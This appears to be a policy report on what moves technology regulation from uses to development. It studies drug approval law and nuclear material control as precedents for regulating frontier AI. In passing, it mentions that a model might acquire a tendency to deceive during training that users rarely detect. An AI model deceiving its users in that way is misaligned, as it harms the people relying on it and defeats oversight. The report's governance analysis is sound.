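# What Moves Technology Regulation from Uses to Development: Past Cases and Frontier AI

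## What regulating uses and regulating development mean

Governments regulate most technologies by regulating the people who use them. Anyone may own a fast car, but the driver must keep to the speed limit. A firm may buy solvent, but it can be fined for dumping the waste in a river. For a few technologies, governments have also regulated the research, materials, manufacture or first sale, sometimes before anyone had used the technology. Well-known examples are medicines, uranium, genetic engineering and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Governments may do the same for frontier models, which are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, but lawmakers still dispute whether to regulate their uses, the models themselves or the companies behind them.

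### The chain from inputs to use

A technology passes through five stages: inputs, research, production, release and use. For an AI model, production is training, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers using very large amounts of data.

Everyday law regulates every stage from inputs to use. American pharmacies must keep cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter and limit how much each customer can buy, because home laboratories use it to make methamphetamine (input). Universities require an ethics board to approve a study on human volunteers before it starts (research). Health inspectors hold dairies to fixed temperatures for pasteurising milk (production). In the European Union, a carmaker needs official approval for a new model before dealers may sell it (release), and drivers must obey speed limits (use).

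A *use rule* applies to what someone does with a technology. Examples are a ban on a harmful application and liability for damage. An *upstream control* applies before use, to inputs, research, production, training or release. The distinction depends on which activity the rule covers, not on whether harm has occurred. A speed limit is a use rule, even when police enforce it against drivers who have hit nobody, because it restricts how people drive and not the making or selling of cars.

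An *upstream shift* is a change from use rules, or from no oversight, to oversight that rests mainly on upstream control. Some shifts run from uses to production. With ozone-depleting chemicals, governments banned certain harmful products, found that the harm continued through others, and limited manufacture instead. Other shifts run from no rule to a rule on research. Rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, came before there was any product to misuse. The two kinds of shift need different explanations because regulators can base a move to production on a record of use rules falling short, but must rely on foresight when they write a new rule on research.

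Regulation can also move from production to inputs. Police had long raided methamphetamine laboratories before legislators put cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient used to make the drug, behind the pharmacy counter. This kind of move extends an existing upstream control further upstream. It also burdens people the earlier control didn't affect, such as those buying medicine for a cold.

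### Why rules on use come first

Use rules are the default for good reasons. Lawmakers can see the harm once someone has misused a thing, so they don't have to guess at it. Use rules also leave harmless users free to carry on. This matters most when a material, tool or piece of knowledge has *dual use*, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Requiring a licence to buy kitchen knives, for example, would burden every cook in order to reach a few attackers. Finally, a court that sits after an accident can judge the facts, instead of relying on a forecast as a regulator must when acting beforehand.

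The economist Steven Shavell illustrates this last advantage in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) with a restaurant that can install sprinklers for $2,000. The sprinklers cut the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm, so they save $3,000 in expected harm, $1,000 more than they cost. Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 per restaurant. Under the negligence rule, which makes a careless party pay for the harm, a court investigates only after a fire. The owner still installs the sprinklers, since $2,000 is less than an expected bill of $4,000 (4% of $100,000). Only 1% of restaurants then have a fire, so a court inquiry that also costs $500 averages $5 per restaurant. Inspecting every restaurant stops being worthwhile once an inspection costs more than $1,000, but a court inquiry stays worthwhile up to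 $100,000, so courts can afford to go into more detail than a fire code does.

Shavell's distinction between checking before harm and checking after it does not exactly match the distinction between upstream controls and use rules. But upstream controls, like checks before harm, are the more expensive option, because someone has to examine harmless laboratories and factories as well as dangerous ones.

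The model also assumes that courts never err and that owners can always pay. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer 2013) drops the first assumption. When courts make mistakes, firms avoid useful business because they can't predict how lawsuits will end. Safety standards that firms can meet in advance may then produce more activity. Use rules therefore leave good uses free only to the extent that firms can predict court rulings.

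On the second assumption, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) had already identified four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer would be sued at all, and how much administration costs. Liability deters people who expect to be sued and can pay the damages. A very large harm can exceed what the injurer can pay, and a harm that is hard to trace to its cause makes a suit unlikely.

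Irreversible harm is the extreme case for liability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), points out that liability for an event that ends humanity is useless, because "there will be no one alive to pay out". It proposes imposing liability on an earlier act, such as deploying an unsafe system without independent safety certification, and making the developer set the money aside beforehand. This is no longer a pure use rule, because it puts a condition on release.

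Use rules also fail where the danger comes before any use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a model that can help someone design dangerous pathogens as "concerning when it exists, not when it is commercially available". A thief could copy such a model, or an employee could misuse it, even if it were never sold. The same work acknowledges that real-world barriers affect how much an attacker gains from a new capability, so the size of the danger does not depend only on whether the model exists. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that some dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, would form during training and that users can rarely detect them, so a use rule would place the duty on the people least able to carry it out.

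Upstream control is still not a substitute for rules on use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even very thorough advance checks cannot reliably foresee harms that emerge only in real use, and calls for better remedies after the fact. Shavell's theoretical model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) similarly shows that society generally does best with both regulation and liability, because regulators know too little and liability deters too little.

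### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments often act late, even though some harms call for early action. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. People working on AI policy still use the idea, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) uses it to frame the question of when to act.

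*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that a young technology keeps changing, and that its effects show only after firms have built it into products, sold them widely and people have arranged their lives around them. By then owners, workers and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are. Millions of polluting cars, for example, were on the road before countries began to clean them up. On this account, shifts from regulating uses to regulating development should be rare, and each one that did happen needs explaining, because a government has to act either early, when it knows least, or late, against an established industry.

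*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, lists the remedies Collingridge proposed, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that a society can later correct, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. The UCLA article tests the dilemma against several decades of experience and finds it weakest in three situations. Two of these are when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as a new engine whose exhaust has well-known chemistry, and when the danger is confined to a few facilities with competent operators, as in nuclear power, where strong control makes up for poor knowledge of rare accidents.

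The remaining situation is research, where the least is known and control is easiest. Public funders can suspend grants or attach conditions to them, and the scientists involved form small networks in which they can debate the risk. When some physicists feared that new particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, experts assessed the danger and the work went ahead. According to the article, such an episode could be read as either responsible management or luck.

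The article also describes the reverse situation, which is a problem for anyone who wants upstream control of AI. When a technology gives people a general capability, the harm depends on what they do with it, and regulation tends to shift from the technology to behaviour. Behaviour is harder to monitor, and rules about it affect personal liberty. The article lists AI among the loosely defined technologies for which a rule can easily target the wrong thing. This reasoning favours regulating uses and conflicts with Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about traits that form in training. Both can be right about different harms, since fraud with a chatbot depends on the person using it, but a model can deceive its own user without any fraudster being involved.

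The early half of the dilemma is also political, because ignorance is sometimes sincere and sometimes a convenient excuse for delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that calls to wait for better evidence served to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They want the first AI rules to aim at finding and studying risks. A duty to test or report requires much less foreknowledge than a ban, so a government can impose one early without claiming to know the harm.

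### Kingdon's policy windows

Collingridge explains delay, but governments sometimes then move very quickly. The American political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described policymaking in Washington as three separate streams. The first is problems, and attention jumps between them. The second is proposals, which officials, academics and lobbyists draft and revise over years. The third is politics, meaning elections, changes of government and swings in the national mood. Major change becomes possible when a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide in a "window of opportunity". In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most of these windows close before anyone uses them.

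The solution therefore usually has to exist before the problem gets attention. Drafting takes years and attention shifts quickly, so advocates prepare a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Proposals survive the wait if they look technically feasible, have a tolerable cost, and have some chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may keep their attention on a problem only when they know that a solution is available.

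Accidents are the most visible way for a window to open, but their effects vary widely. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to invisible damage and an already polarised debate.

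Kingdon's account has weaknesses here. His book has more than 30,000 citations, but DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report the complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on their definitions. With hindsight, an analyst can find a policy window behind almost any law. The account also doesn't explain which link of the chain a new rule will cover. After an oil spill, a legislature might raise the damages that shippers pay or require tankers to have double hulls, and the same window could lead to either rule.

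### Seven candidate conditions

A window alone therefore cannot explain a shift from regulating uses to regulating development. Seven conditions are plausible causes, but they are still hypotheses. This report checks each case below against all seven, including cases where control failed or did not last, because a list that fits only the successes would prove little.

A *triggering event* is a specific accident, discovery or demonstration that puts a new rule on the political agenda. It would cause a shift from regulating uses to regulating development by creating a political opportunity to adopt the rule. Evidence against this explanation would include a shift that happened without a triggering event, or a series of similar events that led to no shift.

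*Failure of use rules* means evidence that rules on uses cannot prevent a harm, because the harm occurs before use, is irreversible, or looks like legitimate use until it is too late to stop. Such evidence gives legislators a reason to consider regulating development, which an accident alone does not. The hypothesis is weaker if governments began regulating development while use rules were working tolerably well, or if they left development unregulated for decades despite proof that use rules had failed.

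A *control point* is a scarce input, or a small group of producers or funders, that the activity depends on and that a regulator can count and inspect. It makes an upstream rule enforceable. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley sees more promise in the large clusters of chips that train AI models, because they are visible and depend on a concentrated supply chain, although the same cluster may serve both commercial and military work. Evidence against this condition would include a lasting control over thousands of scattered actors, or an obvious control point that no government used.

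An *insider warning* is a public warning of danger from the people who do the work. It would ease the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, because insiders can recognise a danger before it harms anyone. If governments ignored such warnings, or acted on outsiders' evidence while insiders objected, the warnings mattered less than they seem to.

The idea of a *ready proposal* follows from Kingdon's reasoning. A ready proposal is a rule or institution that has already been drafted when the triggering event comes, so a government can act before attention moves on. A legislature that began drafting only after the event and still passed a law in time would be a counterexample.

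*Acceptable cost* means that the regulated parties can bear the rule, gain from it, or have substitutes for what it restricts, which would weaken the resistance that makes late control so slow. A rule that lasted despite heavy losses to an industry without substitutes would be evidence against this explanation. Costs have to be judged as they appeared at the time, because a rule that seemed ruinous beforehand can look cheap once engineers have found a way to comply.

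*Rivalry*, meaning competition between states or firms, can lead a government to restrict a technology or to leave it unrestricted. Since this hypothesis fits either outcome, it must predict when each will occur to be testable. Daley reasons that a state that is behind in AI may welcome monitoring, while a leader that expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no incentive to take part. A testable version is that rivalry makes upstream control more likely when the rule also binds the rival or denies it the technology, and less likely when the rule binds only the government's own side. A state that restrained its own developers while a serious rival carried on freely would be evidence against this version.

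## Medicines: from policing labels to approving drugs and trials, 1906 to 1962

In 1906 American officials checked medicines that were already on sale. By 1962 they were approving new medicines before sale and overseeing the earlier experiments on patients. Congress made this change in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a poisoning. The agency in charge, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the model behind calls for an "FDA for AI".

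### A law about labels

The U.S. *Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906* made it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded medicines across state lines. A drug was adulterated if its strength or purity fell below the official standard or below what its seller claimed. It was misbranded if its label was false or misleading, or left out certain ingredients, such as alcohol, morphine or cocaine. Government chemists examined samples, and prosecutors could then ask a court to seize the goods or to fine the shipper up to $200 for a first offence.

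The Act banned harmful ingredients in food and confectionery but not in medicines. Federal law did not require medicines to be safe, so a company could sell a poisonous one as long as the label was accurate. The Act applied to making medicines as well as selling them, so it was already a kind of upstream control, but only over purity and labelling.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors had been safely using sulfanilamide, as a tablet or powder, to treat streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity, which the law didn't require. The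 firm sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the agency made 25 seizures for misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. Walter Campbell, the head of the agency, complained of having to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

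Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search for one company's product. At one establishment they checked 20,000 sales slips. Some prescriptions gave only a name, such as "Mrs. Jackson (no address)", and one inspector found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had left it by custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six had caused the deaths. The manufacturer was an obvious control point, because one check before the first shipment would have replaced a search through hundreds of pharmacies and homes.

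Massengill later paid more than half a million dollars in claims, and its owner pleaded guilty to 174 counts of adulteration and misbranding, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*. But the company had not looked for dangers beforehand, and the owner insisted that it could not have foreseen the result. The threat of damages gives a company little reason to guard against a danger it doesn't suspect.

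### The 1938 Act

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been in Congress since 1933, when the FDA and the Department of Agriculture helped to introduce it after Franklin Roosevelt's election. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, it stalled under heavy resistance, partly because industry wanted the Federal Trade Commission rather than the FDA to police drug advertising. The bill had still not passed even though Campbell could list deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, fatal liver damage from the painkiller cinchophen, and poisonings from radium preparations.

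The elixir deaths led Congress to pass the bill, after its supporters added a section on new drugs to prevent a repetition. Roosevelt signed the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* on 25 June 1938. A manufacturer now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This was *prerelease review*, in which a government or outside body examines a product before the public gets it. It was a mild form, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's own history.

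### Thalidomide and the gap in the 1938 Act

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that was soon on the market in more than 40 countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA that August. She recalled in an oral history for the agency that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a newcomer.

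Kelsey found that many of the doctors' reports in the application read like testimonials. Before each 60-day period ran out, she wrote to Merrell, declared the application incomplete and listed what was missing, so the company had to submit it again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting painful nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. She then asked what it might do to a fetus exposed for months. Merrell had no adequate study, but kept pressing for approval before Christmas, its best season for sedatives. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide.

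Kelsey had not predicted this harm and said the news surprised her. She had refused to approve the drug because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. Requiring the seller to prove safety partly answers Collingridge's problem that regulators know least when control is easiest, because the regulator can stop a product without knowing what is wrong with it.

Thalidomide still reached Americans because the 1938 Act exempted drugs under investigation. A company could give an unapproved drug to doctors for testing without the FDA's permission. Merrell had given Kelsey a list of 30 or 40 investigators, but when the FDA demanded a complete list in April 1962, it learned that more than 1,000 doctors had received the drug. Merrell's salesmen had told many of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. According to the agency's historian John Swann in the FDA's *50th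 Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the doctors gave thalidomide to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. The FDA identified about 17 affected newborns in the United States. About ten of these cases came from the supposed trials, and in the others the parents had obtained the drug abroad.

### A bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 because Americans were struggling with the cost of medicines. The Federal Trade Commission had already examined the prices, patents and marketing of antibiotics in 1958 (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). Kefauver wanted to withhold patents from modified drugs unless they worked significantly better than the originals. He also wanted to let any company make a patented drug after three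 years in return for royalties, according to the medical news outlet MDedge.

Effectiveness came up almost by accident, when a former drug company executive told the hearings that misleading advertising was bad, but that it was worse that some of the products didn't work. Kefauver's 1961 bill therefore included more FDA control over drug investigations. Industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and members of Kefauver's own party opposed the bill, and the White House did not support it at first. Since most of the people closest to the work opposed the new rule, a warning from insiders cannot explain where the bill came from.

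One insider, the Johns Hopkins University heart specialist Helen Taussig, did raise the alarm about thalidomide. She returned from Germany in the spring of 1962 with photographs of affected children, and told both the FDA and a House committee what she had seen. A few press reports followed, and then the story faded. It became national news only in July, after Kefauver and his staff told the *Washington Post* about Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug. According to Kelsey's FDA oral history, five or six years of fighting over drug law "suddenly melted away". Congress passed the amendments unanimously, and they became law on 10 October 1962.

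The *Drug Amendments of 1962* extended control in three directions:

- **Effectiveness.** A company had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug would do what its label said, from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts.
- **Approval.** Nobody could put a new drug into interstate commerce until the government had approved it. The government had 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, either to approve the drug or to offer the company a hearing. This turned prerelease review into *licensing*, a rule that forbids an activity until an authority permits it.
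- **Human trials.** The government could require a company to report its animal tests before giving a drug to any person, to get signed undertakings from its investigators, and to keep records. Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they judged this unfeasible or against the patient's interests.

The law regulated development by controlling trials. Under the rules that followed in 1963, a company had to send the FDA its evidence and its plan before the first human test, years before it had anything to sell. The law also covered production, classing a drug as adulterated if the factory did not follow current good manufacturing practice. Foreign rivals needed the same approval to sell in the United States.

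### How much the disasters explain

According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Both American drug laws followed disasters, but the disasters explain less about the laws than the timing suggests.

The scale of the harm did not decide how strict the law became. Thalidomide was on the market in Britain but not in the United States, yet Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale only in 1963 and did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The United States had few victims but went much further, partly because it already had safety review to build on and partly because Senator Kefauver already had a bill.

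The content of the 1962 law supports the same conclusion. Thalidomide was dangerous, but it seemed to work well as a sedative, so a duty to prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. That duty came from the hearings, and the law had the votes to pass because of the scandal. Even then, the final law left out the price controls Kefauver had originally sought.

The two cases also show that a ready proposal need not already contain the upstream control. In 1937 the pending bill already had a text, sponsors and several years of settled arguments, but its supporters wrote the crucial section on new drugs only after the deaths. In 1962 the bill already dealt with drug investigations, but Senator Jacob Javits added the rule on patients' consent late, prompted by the news that many of Merrell's patients had not known they were taking an experimental drug. The first disaster exposed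 a gap at the point of sale and the second a gap in trials, and each time legislators used the bill at hand to close it. Kingdon's account of policy windows leaves open which stage a new rule will cover, and these cases suggest that it will be the stage where the disaster exposed a gap.

The 1938 law would probably have passed in some form even without the elixir, since Ballentine reports that most of the disputes were over by 1937. Its section on new drugs seems much less likely without the elixir. The 1962 law was less certain to pass, since the whole bill was in doubt until July.

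### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

The costs of the 1962 law became an issue in 1973, when the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of them. He also counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on compounds that nobody has marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to his counts in a table reproduced by Stanford University.

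To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman modeled the supply of new drugs as following demand, measured by such things as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to forecast how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall from that forecast to the law. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports his other findings, that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

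The weak point is the inference that the law caused whatever part of the decline demand could not explain. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas describe several other factors that could have reduced the number of new drugs after 1962. The head of the FDA argued that the easy discoveries of the 1950s had run out, and pointed to similar declines in Europe. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so much that fewer risky drugs would have appeared even if the FDA had done nothing. Better science had also made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have done much of that testing without being required to.

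Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate these causes from the law. British companies had the same scientific opportunities and the same fear of another thalidomide, but were regulated much more lightly until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. They assumed that regulation had caused none of the British decline, which tends to understate the American law's effect. They still concluded that the amendments had raised the average cost of a new American drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. Peltzman was therefore right that the law had a large effect, though he probably overstated it by attributing the whole decline to the law.

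There was also a dispute about what patients had lost. The FDA first replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Peltzman had checked this against the judgements of hospitals, state assistance panels and the American Medical Association, and found that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962. But by 1984 the FDA had concluded, from a review authorised by the 1962 law, that about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work. The two figures cover different products, since the FDA reviewed some 3,400 formulations and Peltzman judged new compounds. Both can be roughly right, in which case the law removed many useless products and also delayed or prevented some good ones.

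The law stayed in place despite these findings. An essay published by the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to such estimates. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could best afford the trials. Some companies adapted by launching their American discoveries in Britain first. The argument over delay continued until 1992, when Congress arranged for drug companies to pay fees towards the FDA's reviews and the agency committed to targets for completing them. These changes sped up reviews and kept the approval requirement.

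## Nuclear material: from promises of peaceful use to control of production, 1946 to the present

Control of nuclear material started near its strictest point, whereas Congress tightened American drug law step by step from a weak start. In 1946 American officials proposed to stop every country from mining its own uranium, and Congress made the federal government the only legal owner of bomb material in the United States. In the 1950s governments loosened these controls and accepted promises of peaceful use instead. They tightened the controls again after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991.

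The rules concern *fissile material*, which can sustain the nuclear chain reaction used in both reactors and bombs. The main fissile materials are plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. *Reprocessing* separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. The following January, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what controls the country should seek through the United Nations. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. The others were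 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives, from a telephone, a chemical and an electrical company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented their findings and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report began with the popular idea of outlawing the bomb while leaving each country free to develop atomic energy. But the peaceful and military work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A reactor built for heat or power also makes plutonium, and under such a ban only the owner's good faith would keep that plutonium out of a bomb. Because the bomb is most useful in a surprise attack, neighbours would doubt the owner's promise not to build one, even if it was sincere.

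The consultants unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard after spending the first part of their seven weeks trying to make it work. Inspectors would have to tell lawful plants from nearly identical unlawful ones. Guarding a single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and they would not know to look for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of. Worst of all, each country's fear that its rival was cheating would give it a reason to cheat first.

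The consultants therefore proposed to forbid the dangerous activities, whatever their purpose. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium (a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material once some uranium is available). It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. For anyone else, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing" uranium ore would be illegal. Other countries could treat an unauthorised mine as a warning without waiting for proof that someone meant to misuse the ore.

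Barnard and colleagues would have given the Authority any activity that solved one of three problems, or could do so after small alterations: obtaining the raw material, producing fissile material in sufficient quantity and quality, or turning it into a weapon. They considered medical tracers and small research reactors safe, as well as some power reactors if their fuel had been treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. They estimated that the Authority's own plants would have to generate about half of all nuclear power, because the safe reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make. They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the technology changed, which was one reason they proposed giving the Authority laboratories as well as inspectors.

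The scheme depended on the fact that atomic energy required uranium, and that rich deposits of uranium occurred only in special geological conditions. The consultants conceded that protection would have been vastly more difficult if engineers could have drawn atomic energy from clay or iron.

Even so, the plan offered warning more than prevention. A government could still seize an Authority plant on its own soil, and the other countries would then have to decide whether to act. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would gain much from a seizure. They left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

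### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added automatic punishment for violations, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. He also insisted that no country should be able to veto a punishment. The Soviet Union relied on its veto in the Security Council, where it expected to be outvoted.

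The two governments also disagreed about whether international control or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each after the matching stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* describes a Soviet counterproposal that required states to stop making atomic bombs and to destroy existing ones within months. At the time, only the United States had any. The American plan would have had foreigners survey Soviet uranium while the United States still had its bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

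At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The vote had no practical effect without Soviet agreement, and the US Department of Energy's official history describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union meanwhile continued a crash programme to build its own bomb.

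Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but a milder plan would probably have failed too. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The original report also depended on cooperation between the two powers, as Los Alamos National Laboratory points out.

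Baruch's plan failed even though it would eventually have bound both sides, so the idea that rivalry favours upstream control when a rule also binds the rival needs refining. The plan would have bound the two sides at different times, and neither trusted the other to complete the later stages.

### State ownership and secrecy at home

Congress could control production inside the United States without a rival country's agreement. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country. With minor exceptions for research, the commission also owned every plant that could produce such material. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore.

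The Act also controlled knowledge. It defined "restricted data" as all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power, unless the commission had released it. Ordinary secrecy rules require an official to classify a document, but restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and lawyers came to call it "born secret". As written, the rule applied even to a scientist who worked alone, with no government money or papers. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also stopped most cooperation with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the wartime bomb.

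This law was much stricter than the drug laws, and it passed within a year of Hiroshima, partly because the government already owned the wartime plants and no private nuclear industry existed to object. Atomic scientists also influenced the law. Many lobbied against an earlier bill that they feared would leave the army in charge, and they backed Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill for civilian control. McMahon's first draft was fairly permissive about sharing scientific information, but Congress tightened it after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

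Secrecy has worked less well than control of material. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by spies inside the wartime project. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer had pieced the article together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the courts have never settled whether the government may keep a private person's idea secret when it comes from unclassified sources.

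### Atoms for Peace

By the end of 1952 Britain had also tested a bomb, and other countries were building reactors. American secrecy no longer protected a monopoly, and it kept American companies out of a market that others might take. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the nuclear powers should contribute fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. His programme, Atoms for Peace, offered other countries help with nuclear research and power in return for a promise not to use that help for weapons.

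The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 put this into law. At home, it let private companies build and own reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fissile material until Congress changed the rule in 1964. Domestic policy moved from state monopoly to licensing, which is still an upstream control. The change was greater abroad, where the United States could now supply reactors and fuel to a government that guaranteed it would not use them for weapons or any other military purpose.

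The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check such promises. Under its *safeguards*, a government reports how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors measure, seal and film the material to confirm the figures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 widened the system. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It set no limit on enrichment or reprocessing.

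This arrangement of national plants, a pledge and inspectors was close to the one Lilienthal's group had dismissed. It has worked better than they predicted. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspection is only part of the reason, since many governments relied on an American or Soviet ally for protection and had little desire for a bomb. But the group had assumed in 1946 that nearly every capable country would be tempted to cheat, and most were not.

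### India's test and the suppliers' response

India, one of the countries that stayed outside the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water (a material the reactor needed to run) from the United States. India had promised both suppliers to use their help for peaceful purposes only. The reactor's supply agreement predated the IAEA, and no international inspectors monitored the reactor.

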